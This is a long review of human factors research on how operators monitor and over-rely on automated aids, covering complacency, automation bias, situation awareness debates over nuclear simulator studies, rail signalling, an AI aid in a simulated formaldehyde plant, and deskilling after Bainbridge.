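According to Aerossurance, Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch classified "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75 per cent of the accidents and incidents involving track workers that it examined from 2005 onwards. Aerossurance warns that the term may sometimes have been a convenient label. After a near miss near Doncaster in 2015, all members of the work team agreed that complacency had played a part, but the details are more informative. They had walked back from the site earlier that day with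 trains still running and nothing had gone wrong, so they assumed it would be safe to do the same after lunch.

Gemma Innes-Jones, of the consultancy LR Scandpower, recommended at a 2012 chemical engineers' conference on hazards that, instead of labelling people complacent, companies ask whether they had failed to see a risk or had seen it and accepted it. The answer affects what a company should do next. An operator who doesn't know that a forecast can fail during start-up needs information, whereas one who knows and still skips the check may need more time or fewer other tasks.

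Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the critics in 2008, mainly defending situation awareness, mental workload and trust, which had come under the same attack. They argued that many experiments support these ideas, and that researchers can measure them separately from a person's performance, through behaviour, physiology and questionnaires. They also pointed to computational models. For complacency, *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) presents a neural network that reproduces the basic effect and the difference between constant and variable reliability. The concept of complacency is therefore precise enough to program, although reproducing known results is easier than predicting new ones.

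Their defence works for complacency only if researchers measure checking separately from missed faults, which the 1993 experiment did not do. The idea was still testable, because Parasuraman and colleagues predicted in advance that people with variable automation would do better, and the results could have contradicted them.

The companion experiment by Bahner and colleagues best answers both objections. The researchers measured how students checked nine correct diagnoses, before there was any error to explain. Students who later rejected a wrong diagnosis had opened 89 per cent of the relevant readings during this period, while those who accepted it had opened 49 per cent. Here the researchers could observe complacency before the error occurred, and it was associated with a greater risk of error.

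In the 2012 experiment, however, users who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened about as many of the necessary readings as those who rejected it. Of the 18 who accepted it, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They had spent less time on each reading than the people who noticed the error. Reichenbach and colleagues questioned participants straight after a similar failure and concluded that some had looked at the contradictory data without taking it in. Sampling is therefore a good measure of whether people look, but it can overstate how well they check. The same is true of a control-room log that records which screens an operator opened.

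### Recent studies of automated driving

Much recent research on monitoring concerns partially automated cars, in which software drives while a person watches and stays responsible. The person's task resembles supervising an automated process, but drivers have only seconds to respond. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, people drove repeatedly with a system that worked reliably until the end of the last drive. Their trust rose slightly in the early drives and then levelled off. When the system failed, 19 of the 22 drivers intervened only after passing a speed-limit sign, by which time they were speeding. Eight of these came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and two drivers hit the obstacle. Moray and Inagaki's objection applies here too, because a late response alone does not show that a driver was watching too little.

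Drivers may not stay wary for long after a failure. In *How Can I Trust You?*, 20 drivers' trust fell after the automation failed, but was rising again ten seconds after the second failure ended. In Reichenbach and colleagues' process-control simulation, trust also partly recovered after an early failure, but people kept checking more carefully for the rest of the session.

How often the automation fails in an experiment also matters. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) simulated a silent failure in every automated drive, with a motorcycle crossing the car's path, and warned participants that the system was still in development and could cause collisions. This is a useful test of how people step in when automation fails without warning, but drivers who meet a failure on every drive have good reason to keep watching, unlike an operator whose tool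 has worked for a year.

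## Errors caused by wrong or silent advice

Automation bias concerns how people use a system's output to make decisions, while complacency concerns how they monitor the system. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who studied automation bias in pilots of highly automated aircraft, describe it as using automated cues as a mental short cut, a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". It can lead to omission errors, in which people fail to act on a problem because the tool did not flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow the tool's wrong advice even though contrary evidence is available.

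### A leak and a wrong diagnosis

Suppose an operator is sending liquid propane from a storage vessel to a heater when a flange in the pipe starts to leak. The meter at the vessel reads 50 tonnes an hour and the meter at the heater reads 47. The control room has an AI diagnosis aid, but its training data contained only larger leaks, so it gives no alert. The operator takes this to mean all is well and doesn't open the page with the two readings. This is an omission error, and it lets propane keep escaping at three tonnes an hour.

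Half an hour later the leak has grown and the pressure at the heater is falling. The aid now reports that the feed valve is stuck partly shut and recommends opening it further. But the vessel meter reading has risen to 54 tonnes an hour, and a partly shut valve would have lowered it. An operator who follows the advice makes a commission error and makes the leak worse. If every instrument that could show the advice was wrong had been out of service, following it would have done the same damage but would not have been a commission error.

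The operator was also complacent if the company required operators to compare the two meters every 15 minutes and nobody had done so for an hour. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, note that researchers disagree on whether complacency and automation bias are separate, and they use the terms interchangeably. The distinction is useful in a control room, though, because an operator can compare the meters on schedule and still accept the wrong diagnosis.

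It can be reasonable to treat a tool's silence as evidence that nothing is wrong. If a leak is present in one hour out of 1,000 and the aid detects 90 per cent of leaks, the chance of a leak when the aid gives no alert is only about one in 10,000. But if the aid cannot recognise small leaks, its silence is no evidence that there are none. Alberdi (2009) warns that the word "over-reliance" can obscure several causes of omission errors, and that more training addresses only some of them.

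### The 1999 experiment

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people with and without an automated aid on the same events. In a simple flight simulator, 80 students kept a target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions. The researchers told the students that the aid could fail but the map and gauges were always right.

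Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the results of this experiment. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), compared with 0.18 (3 per cent) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 per cent). Only one person followed none of them, and 23 per cent followed all six.

This design partly answers Moray and Inagaki's objection that people may miss signals even if they divide their attention perfectly. The group without the aid had the same gauges and the same joystick task, and caught nearly every signal. The aided group did no better at the joystick task, so there is no sign that they put the attention they saved to better use.

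The students followed the aid even though they did not think it was infallible. On average, they estimated that it announced about 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Those who felt that it let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds. In Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), Skitka gave a simpler explanation, that people like to take short cuts.

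In a follow-up experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs with the same kind of aid. On average, they missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, with no significant difference between individuals and pairs. However, the second person in each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, so the experiment did not test a dedicated checker.

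The participants were students earning course credit, and their mistakes had no consequences for them. The aid was also wrong or silent in 12 cases out of 100, far more often than a plant would accept. The percentages are therefore a poor prediction of what would happen in a control room, but the difference between the two groups is too large to be explained by chance.

### Pilots and the false engine fire

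Trained pilots made similar errors. In one set of simulated flights, the cockpit's alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. According to Aviation Today, researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without further signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

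The article also describes a simulation by other researchers in which 75 per cent of crews with a checklist that automatically sensed the aircraft's state shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of crews with a paper checklist. It gives no sample size for either simulation. A false fire warning is also an unusually hard test, because ignoring a real fire could be fatal. Even so, the pilots' answers show that they did not think they were just being cautious.

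Manzey and colleagues describe another flight experiment, by Sarter and Schroeder, on ice forming on the wings or tail. Pilots with an aid made more correct decisions than unaided pilots when the aid was right, and fewer when it was wrong. Many followed the wrong advice although they could feel from the aircraft's movements that it didn't fit. Wrong advice impaired pilots' decisions more when the aid recommended a response as well as naming the problem.

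A person who makes a commission error may not have looked at the contrary evidence, or may have seen it and given it too little weight. Skitka tested this with written scenarios. In one, 70 students read that a computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. They made 18 choices as the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges varied. They had no overall preference for the computer and mostly chose the more reliable source. Another 69 students, given a similar scenario about a car, also showed no overall preference. Skitka concluded that commission errors come mainly from failing to check. But both scenarios showed the students the conflict, whereas a control-room operator first has to notice it.

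### Looking without seeing

People can check the right data and still not notice that it conflicts with an automated aid's advice. In a 2012 process-control study by Manzey and colleagues, this happened to most of the students who accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis. The readings were clear enough, since 13 of 14 students without the aid diagnosed the same fault correctly.

While the aid was right, students who would later catch its error and students who would miss it spent about the same time on each reading. When it was wrong, those who caught the error slowed down, while the others kept to their usual pace, as if the readings had confirmed the diagnosis.

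In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. They then asked which readings the student had opened and what they had shown. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis:

- Six had not opened all the readings they needed.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was actually much lower.
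- One had opened them all and correctly reported the contradiction, but could give no clear reason for following the aid.

The students are unlikely to have seen the conflict and simply forgotten it, since only four of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis could not recall all the readings they had checked. But the evidence for looking without seeing still comes from very few people. The overall error rate also varies a lot with the set-up, from 12.5 per cent in this experiment to 43 per cent in the first and as high as 75 per cent in earlier work by the same laboratory.

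In the propane example, an operator who never opens the meter page needs a reason to look. A rule to always check the meters would not help an operator who opens the page but mistakes 54 tonnes an hour for a normal reading. An operator who notices the high reading but blames the meter needs a way to find out which instrument is wrong.

### The attentional model

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review combines complacency and automation bias in one model. The model starts with three influences on attention: the tool (its reliability and consistency), the situation (other tasks and workload) and the person (attitude to automation and current alertness).

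These influences can draw a person's attention away from the raw data. The person may open fewer readings, or open them without taking them in, and so increasingly rely on the tool to understand the plant. This does no visible harm while the tool is right. If the tool then misses a fault, the person is likely to make an omission error, and if it gives a wrong diagnosis, a commission error.

Each time a person skips a check and nothing goes wrong, they become more likely to skip it again, a process called learned carelessness. Noticing a failure restores some caution. In a plant with a good tool, a person may skip a check without consequence every day but notice a failure perhaps once in several years.

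The 88-student experiment supports the second half of the loop better than the first. Two of the 44 students who were given a wrong diagnosis at the start accepted another at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who were not. But a longer run of correct diagnoses did not make errors more common. Six of 44 students accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and five of 44 did so after 20. Learned carelessness may take months to develop, in which case a two-hour experiment would not detect it.

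The model explains why people fail to look, or look without noticing, better than it explains why someone who understands the conflict still sides with the tool. Romeo and Conti point to other causes, such as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and remember whatever fits an existing belief. They also cite an earlier review that found automation bias even in people with only one task, and linked it more closely to mental load than to the number of tasks. An engineer checking a single difficult calculation may therefore be at risk too.

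### Experience and wrong advice in medicine

Some of the best evidence on whether experience protects people from wrong advice comes from studies of doctors. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified 80 to 82 per cent of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20 per cent of the time, the moderately experienced 25 per cent and the very experienced 45 per cent.

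Experience therefore helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right after wrong advice. These figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so they do not show how the radiologists would have done without advice. Experience may help less with omission errors. Mosier's group found that experienced pilots were more likely to miss events that the automation had not announced.

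Romeo and Conti's review covers 35 experiments with 19,774 participants, published between January 2015 and April 2025, in fields including healthcare and psychology. It finds that professional expertise, knowledge of AI and the effort needed to verify an output influence automation bias, and that explanations often fail to reduce it. The review left out conference papers and preprints, and its main search terms included the word "professional", so it may have missed some relevant experiments.

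### Why text differs from an alarm

There is still little direct evidence on automation bias with language models. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a paper on AI in nuclear safety review, reports a randomised trial in which doctors used GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to assess chest pain. Their accuracy rose from 47 to 65 per cent for one group of patients and from 63 to 80 per cent for another. These large gains do not show how often the doctors would have caught a wrong answer. The paper's evidence of harm comes from other tools. In one study, trainee doctors' accuracy in reading heart traces fell from 57 to 48 per cent when researchers deliberately made the software's interpretations wrong.

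Errors in written advice could be harder to catch than errors in an alarm. An operator can check an alarm's single claim against one or two instruments, but a written diagnosis may contain 40 claims. If each is 99 per cent likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is about one in three. If there is one error, a reader who checks ten of the 40 claims at random has a one-in-four chance of finding it. Usually all ten will be correct, which may make the reader more confident in the other 30.

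Omissions are also harder to see in text than on an alarm panel. A page that discusses the pump, the feed valve and the heater looks complete even if it leaves out the leak, whereas an unlit panel doesn't imply that everything has been considered. Stein suggests that a tool's account of the likely problem can also narrow a reviewer's search for other explanations. This can happen even if the reviewer ignores no evidence, because they may never think to ask about another cause.

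Written advice can also give operators a reason to dismiss contrary evidence. In the 88-student experiment, only one person knowingly went against the readings, but the aid gave no argument for its diagnosis. A language model might generate the explanation that the propane operator's vessel meter tends to read high in cold weather. If this sounds plausible, the operator could notice and understand the conflict but still open the valve. A model could also help by listing the readings that would prove its diagnosis wrong, so that the operator could check those first.

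### Errors caused and errors prevented

An aid can cause new errors and still improve overall accuracy. In the 1999 experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses where the aid was right and lost about six where it was wrong or silent. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, found the same pattern in a simulated air traffic control task. Compared with working unaided, people were more accurate when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong.

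If g is the gain in accuracy when the advice is right and h is the loss when it is wrong, gains and losses cancel out overall when the tool's error rate is g / (g + h). This assumes that all errors are equally serious. The table applies the formula to three sets of results, including those from a study of US clinicians described by Stein.

| Experiment | Gain from right advice (percentage points) | Loss from wrong or missing advice (percentage points) | Break-even error rate |
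|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka: students, flight simulator | 13 | 52 | 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues: students, process control | 9 | 36 | 20% |
| Stein: clinicians, written cases | 3 to 4 | 11 | 20 to 28% |

These figures are rough, and their close agreement is probably partly luck. But in all three cases, wrong advice lowered accuracy roughly three to four times as much as right advice raised it, so an aid would improve average accuracy as long as it was wrong less than about one time in five. Most tools a plant would consider buying should easily meet that standard.

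In a plant, the errors an aid prevents and the errors it causes rarely cost the same. At the rates in the first two rows, an aid that is wrong once in 100 cases prevents about 25 errors for each one it causes. If the prevented errors are mostly slow diagnoses of routine faults that cost 10,000 dollars each, the aid saves about 250,000 dollars. If the error it causes is a release that costs 10 million dollars, the plant loses far more than it saves. The balance reverses if the aid also catches releases that operators would have missed.

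A company therefore needs to count serious errors separately from routine ones and consider whether people can recover from them. In the process-control simulation, the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, so students knew they had to try again. An operator who opens a feed valve onto a propane leak may not have time for a second attempt.

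## Situation awareness under increasing automation

An operator who has acted on a wrong diagnosis can recover only by working out what the plant is really doing. This takes situation awareness, which is knowing the current state of the process, what that state means and where it is heading. For someone filling a petrol tank from a ship, it might mean knowing that the level is 12 metres, that it is rising faster than it should at the ship's stated pumping rate, and that the tank will overflow in 40 minutes.

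An operator who reads the tank level by hand every hour picks up some of this knowledge by doing the job, but one who supervises software that reads the level, forecasts the finishing time and switches tanks has to make a separate effort to acquire it. Researchers describe people who have lost track of an automated process as "out of the loop". Concern about this loss of awareness is closely related to one the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised in 1983 about operators' skills.

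### The lumberjack effect

Many researchers expect that automating more of a task improves routine performance but leaves people less able to cope when the machine fails. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does. A common scheme divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the propane example, software automates the first stage if it displays the two flow meters side by side, the second if it diagnoses a leak, the third if it recommends shutting the feed valve, and the fourth if it shuts the valve. The degree of automation rises as the machine takes on later stages or does more within a stage.

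If the effect is real, it could make people much less effective as a safeguard. Suppose operators catch nine in ten errors made by a tool that only diagnoses, but five in ten made by a tool that also chooses the action. The share that gets through would rise from a tenth to a half, so the more automated tool would have to make errors a fifth as often to keep the plant equally safe.

The main evidence for the trade-off is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues. They ranked the versions of the automation in each experiment from least to most automated, then used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure how closely this ranking matched people's results. On average, a higher degree of automation was associated with better routine performance (0.51), worse performance after a failure (−0.34) and lower situation awareness (−0.29). It was also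 associated with a lower workload (−0.24), although this result narrowly missed statistical significance. The harm seemed most likely when automation chose the action as well as analysing information.

Only nine of the 18 experiments contributed results on how people performed the main task after a failure, and "failure" meant that the automation broke down completely and people had to take the task back. Failure is obvious when an AI tool goes blank, but not when it gives wrong advice. Eleven experiments contributed evidence on awareness, and some of them measured it only indirectly. For example, Onnasch and her colleagues accepted omission and commission errors as signs of low awareness. Where they did so, the results cannot show that low awareness caused the errors, because the errors were the only evidence of low awareness.

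The participants were also mostly students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else: two used military personnel, one used air traffic controllers and one used airline pilots. More automation improved the pilots' routine performance, made it worse in one of the military experiments and made no significant difference in the other two. None of the three experiments that reported results for situation awareness showed a significant change in it.

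These four experiments are weak evidence against the trade-off too. The meta-analysis scored any difference that was not statistically significant as zero, and small experiments often miss real differences. One of the military experiments had six participants, and the other had three for each degree of automation. In Sarter and Schroeder's icing study, the experiment with pilots, wrong advice did more harm if the aid also recommended a response. The lumberjack effect predicts this pattern, and it appeared in professionals, but the meta-analysis's measure of failure did not cover wrong advice.

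### A test with licensed nuclear crews

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction using data from a 2002 experiment at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. Eight crews of three licensed nuclear operators each worked through four scenarios in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the work of an entire control room. They followed the procedures manually in one scenario, and a computerised procedure system did progressively more of the work in the other three.

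Each scenario began with a routine test of the plant's pressure relief system. The crew spent about 30 minutes opening and closing 16 pilot valves and checking that the relief valves closed. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open. The computerised procedure could not continue because the plant did not meet the conditions for the next step. The crew was supposed to notice the fault and close a separate block valve to stop the flow.

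The researchers then introduced a disturbance, such as a leak or the loss of a condenser pump, which triggered the relief system. With a relief valve stuck open, the crew had to close the block valve quickly to prevent a rapid fall in temperature and a loss of coolant. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically and the relief system operated again, so the crew had to deal with the stuck valve once more.

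Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Automation accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in awareness scores. It had no significant effect on crews' workload, response time or handling of the fault.

Two other studies from the same research programme had similar results. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning describe an experiment in a French simulator in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on performance during failures, awareness or workload. The experiment is weak evidence about control-room crews, because most participants were engineers who worked alone and did not have to use the computerised procedures. In a 2009 study at Halden, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with failures.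 Experts identified 17 cases in which operators had probably fallen out of the loop, but Jamieson and Skraaning report that the expected decline in performance did not occur.

### The dispute over the nuclear study

Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment could not support such a strong conclusion. Three of the four had worked on the 2014 meta-analysis. Mica Endsley, who developed much of the theory of situation awareness, joined the criticism in 2024.

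Wickens and colleagues objected mainly that the experiment tested a failure of the plant rather than of the computerised procedure system. A relief valve stuck open, but the system never recommended a wrong step or hid a problem. A working system that helps people to manage faults might well improve their handling of a stuck valve. Wickens and colleagues wanted to see what happened when the system itself became unavailable or made mistakes. Endsley disagreed, because many real automation failures begin with a fault in the equipment that the automation controls. The procedure system did stop being useful when the valve stuck, so the experiment tested one kind of failure, but it provides little evidence about whether crews would have noticed bad advice.

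The researchers used an unusual measure of awareness. At the end of each scenario, operators rated how important eight plant readings had been, and the researchers scored how well these ratings agreed with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues object that someone can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. A good score may also reflect general knowledge of the plant. They prefer methods that ask for current values, such as the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, in which researchers normally pause the simulation and question the operator.

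Endsley added that ratings made at the end may reflect what operators had worked out by then rather than what they knew when the valve stuck. Jamieson and Skraaning responded that the valve problem recurred throughout the scenario and that pausing a simulation interferes with the work. The researchers had designed the questionnaire to capture some of what an earlier eye-tracking measure recorded, and that measure had agreed moderately well with a more conventional test of awareness. That agreement makes the questionnaire more plausible but does not show that it measures knowledge of current plant conditions. General plant knowledge alone is unlikely to explain the rise, since the same operators worked at all four degrees of automation. Something about the more automated procedures seems to have helped them recognise which readings mattered.

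Eight crews are also very few, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect if automation had made crews somewhat slower to close the block valve. In response, Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. They calculated that the larger analysis had a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed, yet it found no significant change in response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This is a good answer to the objection for effects at least that large.

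Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledged that their study did not measure routine performance. The lumberjack effect predicts that more automation improves performance in normal work but worsens it after a failure, so the experiment could test only the second prediction. This limitation matters less for the study of major accidents, where performance after a failure is most important.

The operators' own ratings did fit the trade-off. As automation increased, they reported more of the difficulties associated with being out of the loop, and the degree of automation accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in these ratings. Wickens and colleagues think this result deserved more weight in the study. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that operators might have been unfamiliar with the new system or disliked it. The ratings cannot show that crews missed anything, but they are a reason to be cautious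 about the awareness scores, because the same operators scored higher on awareness while feeling less in touch with the process.

Endsley also pointed out that every scenario included a stuck valve, so a crew was unlikely to be surprised after the first one. She argued that the crews had few competing tasks, which made them less likely to fall out of the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the crews had several problems to diagnose at once, and that many failed to find the block-valve solution or to reapply it in later scenarios. They had also randomised the order of the conditions so that no one degree of automation always came first, but a crew would still find the fourth stuck valve less surprising than the first.

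The underlying disagreement is about what the lumberjack effect claims. Jamieson and Skraaning read it as a general law, which a well-run experiment with real operators can contradict. Endsley reads it as a claim that more automation makes out-of-the-loop problems more likely, depending on competing tasks, training and how clearly the display shows what the automation is doing. She even accepts that awareness can rise when automation frees people's attention and they have nothing else to do. That is plausible, but a theory that allows awareness to rise or fall gives designers little help unless it can predict which will happen in a given control room.

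By Endsley's count, 58 per cent of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents involved people who were out of the loop or had poor situation awareness. These cases show that the problem also affects professionals outside the laboratory, but they cannot show that a higher degree of automation makes it more common, because the list leaves out flights on which the crew coped.

### What counts as an automation failure

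The argument over the stuck valve led to a wider debate about what researchers should call an automation failure. In 2024, Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a classification based partly on airline accidents. Elementary failures are losses of function, such as a crashed aid or malfunctioning software. In systemic failures, the automation may work as designed, but in conditions its designers did not plan for or with data from a faulty sensor. In interaction breakdowns, operators cannot tell what the automation is doing, perhaps because it has entered a hidden mode. Skraaning and Jamieson put human and organisational problems, such as inadequate training, in a separate group.

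The AI aid's failure to warn of the small propane leak would be systemic, because its software and hardware were working normally. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for a failing component until it no longer can. An AI controller would do this if it kept opening a valve to make up for a slow leak.

Experiments have largely neglected failures of this kind. One commentary on the classification reported a review of 164 studies of automated driving, only two of which used systemic failures. In another commentary, the psychologist Shayne Loft noted that most experiments, including his own, schedule a fixed number of failures at random, so participants can learn how often the automation fails but not when to expect it. Real operators often know which conditions cause trouble, and this knowledge could make them better than students at anticipating a failure, though it would not help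 with a condition that nobody has seen before.

Endsley objected that the classification mixes causes with effects, and that there is no evidence that people respond differently to each type. Skraaning and Jamieson accepted the lack of evidence and have begun experiments on systemic failures in nuclear control. For AI tools, the most important difference is probably whether the operator can see that something has failed. Neither the 2014 meta-analysis nor the nuclear experiment tested a tool that kept running but was wrong. The failure results in the meta-analysis came from automation that stopped working, and the nuclear experiment used a plant fault that halted the procedure.

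### Automation in rail signalling

*Impact of Automation*, a study of British rail signallers by Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, is a second test with experts and realistic equipment. It compared three ways of routing trains that were already in everyday use. At the lowest level of automation, signallers set every route by hand. At the middle level, trains followed preset paths unless the signaller intervened. At the highest level, software used the timetable to choose routes and resolve conflicts between trains.

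Six signallers from a large London signal box, all with at least five years' experience there, worked at each level of automation for half an hour in a simulator. After 15 minutes, a researcher announced that a platform at a busy station had closed. The signallers then had to route trains around it and could not rely on the software to make the right decisions.

| Degree of automation | Average performance score | Workload before the closure (scale of 1 to 9) | Workload after the closure |
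|---|---|---|---|
| High | 84.8% | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Medium | 81.8% | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Low | 75.2% | 4.4 | 5.5 |

Experts therefore also showed the benefits expected in routine work. Workload was lowest with high automation even after the closure, but it also rose most steeply, roughly doubling. Balfe and colleagues suggest that signallers had to work to re-engage with the task and rebuild their awareness. With high automation, they had spent much more of their time sitting back and watching the screens. After the closure, they sat up, took more active control, and often restricted the software's options with a device meant to protect blocked track.

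The experiment did not show whether automation made the signallers worse at handling the disruption. The simulator gave one performance score for each half-hour, so the researchers could not assess the period after the closure separately. They did not measure situation awareness because they had no validated method of measuring it in rail signalling. They also told the signallers about the closure, whereas an operator with a faulty AI tool would first have to discover that something was wrong.

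A recent nuclear experiment also supports fairly high automation. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, compared several schemes for controlling a simulated steam generator. A highly automated scheme and "consensual operation", which depends on agreement between the operator and the machine, gave the best overall results. A company choosing between these schemes would still need to know how operators perform when the automation makes a mistake.

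### AI advice in a simulated chemical plant

The closest evidence on AI tools in chemical plants comes from a simulated factory that makes formaldehyde from methanol. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) compared chemical engineering students who had on-screen procedures with others who had the same procedures and an AI aid. They report 47 participants in total, but group sizes of 23 and 25, which add up to 48.

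The aid combined two models. A probabilistic model built from expert knowledge identified the likely fault, sometimes before an alarm sounded, and selected the relevant steps of the procedure. If a step required the student to adjust a control by hand, a second model, trained by trial and error in the simulator, recommended an exact setting. The aid showed this setting only if it fell within the first model's range of reasonable values. Students dealt with failures in the pressure control of a methanol tank, in its nitrogen supply and in a temperature controller. The temperature controller failure set off a flood of alarms and could overheat the reactor.

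Students with the aid reacted sooner, recovered the plant faster and followed the prescribed actions more accurately. They also had fewer alarms and reported a lower workload. But their situation awareness scores were lower, and the final consequences, such as a plant shutdown or an overheated reactor, were about the same in both groups. Abbas and colleagues write in the abstract that the results indicate increased situation awareness, which contradicts the paper's group comparison.

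The aid sped up recovery without changing the final outcome. Faster recovery can save money and leave more time for the next problem, but preventing a major accident depends on whether the plant reaches a safe state at all. The aid was least effective during the alarm flood, when the workload was greatest. Students using it became less accurate and found the work harder. Its recommended settings changed quickly, and students struggled to follow them while dealing with the alarms.

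The drop in awareness fits the lumberjack effect, but part of it may come from how the researchers measured it. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the wider study, which had 92 participants and four versions of the control room. During the simulation, researchers asked participants without AI which alarm they should check first and why, but asked those with AI what the aid's suggestion was about and whether it was clear. The first question also came as early as the second minute for the AI group, compared with around the sixth minute for many others. The two sets of scores are therefore not strictly comparable.

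This also makes another result harder to interpret. Among students with the aid, those who more often accepted its suggestions had higher awareness scores. The aid may have helped them understand the plant, or people who paid attention to the suggestions may have been better at answering questions about them.

Participants who had the AI aid varied in how much they relied on it. Amazu and colleagues observed that many preferred the ordinary on-screen procedures, and some used the AI only when they were short of time. Others tried to follow both but stopped using the AI when they thought the two conflicted. Several did not notice the AI's suggestions straight away. The averages for the AI group therefore combine people who depended on the aid with people who largely ignored it, and could understate its effects on those who used it most.

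The biggest gap in the study is that the aid never failed. Abbas and colleagues treated its recommendations as optimal and counted any departure from them as a student error. Without a wrong recommendation, the study could not distinguish a student who followed every suggestion without understanding it from one who checked each suggestion against the plant's readings, since both would have scored well.

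### What a decisive experiment would need

A better test would use licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, with competing tasks like those of a real shift. Some crews would have an aid that only diagnoses faults, and others would have one that also recommends or carries out the response. The 2014 meta-analysis found that harm was most likely at the boundary between these two kinds of aid. The aid would have to fail without an obvious sign, by missing a fault or giving a wrong but believable diagnosis. A separate scenario with a plant fault and correct advice would show how much each aid helps when it works.

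The researchers would need to measure routine performance and the response to the failure. Shortly before the failure, they would also need to ask every crew the same questions about current plant values and what was likely to happen next. If the more automated crews knew less and were more likely to miss the error, the result would support the lumberjack effect. If they knew just as much but still followed the bad advice, automation bias would be the more likely cause.

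Researchers could test each crew on an unexpected failure only once, because the crew would probably be more careful afterwards, so the experiment would need many crews. Suppose one crew in five misses the error with the less automated aid and one in two misses it with the more automated aid. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this large difference at the usual significance level, the researchers would need about 39 crews in each group. With three people per crew, they would need 234 licensed operators, nearly ten times as many as in the nuclear study. Several companies could reach this number together by including the same failure in their regular simulator training.

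## Loss of skill through use of AI tools

Even operators who know exactly what state the plant is in may no longer know what to do about it. Suppose a control room has relied on an AI diagnosis aid for ten years. An operator who once found propane leaks by comparing two flow meters may have become slow at it through lack of practice, which is called deskilling. A recruit who joined after the aid arrived may never have learned how. The plant may also lose the skill through retirement, even if no one forgets it. If 20 operators learned it before the aid arrived and two of them retire each year, none will be left after ten years.

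These losses need different tests. To detect deskilling, researchers have to test the same people before and after a period of using the tool. To find out whether newcomers are learning, they have to compare trainees who use the tool with trainees who don't. A plant manager can count how many people on each shift can still do the work without the tool.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argues that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, whose job becomes mostly watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

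An operator who takes over from automation needs more skill than on an ordinary day, because something has usually gone wrong and the process needs unusual actions. But the automation now does the ordinary work through which operators used to practise. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator who spends long enough only watching the process may become a beginner again. Such an operator will also struggle to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

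She expected mental skills to deteriorate in the same way. People recall knowledge quickly only if they use it often. They build it up by acting on a process and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. If an operator diagnosed 100 faults a year and an aid took over the 95 routine ones, the operator would practise on only the five hardest.

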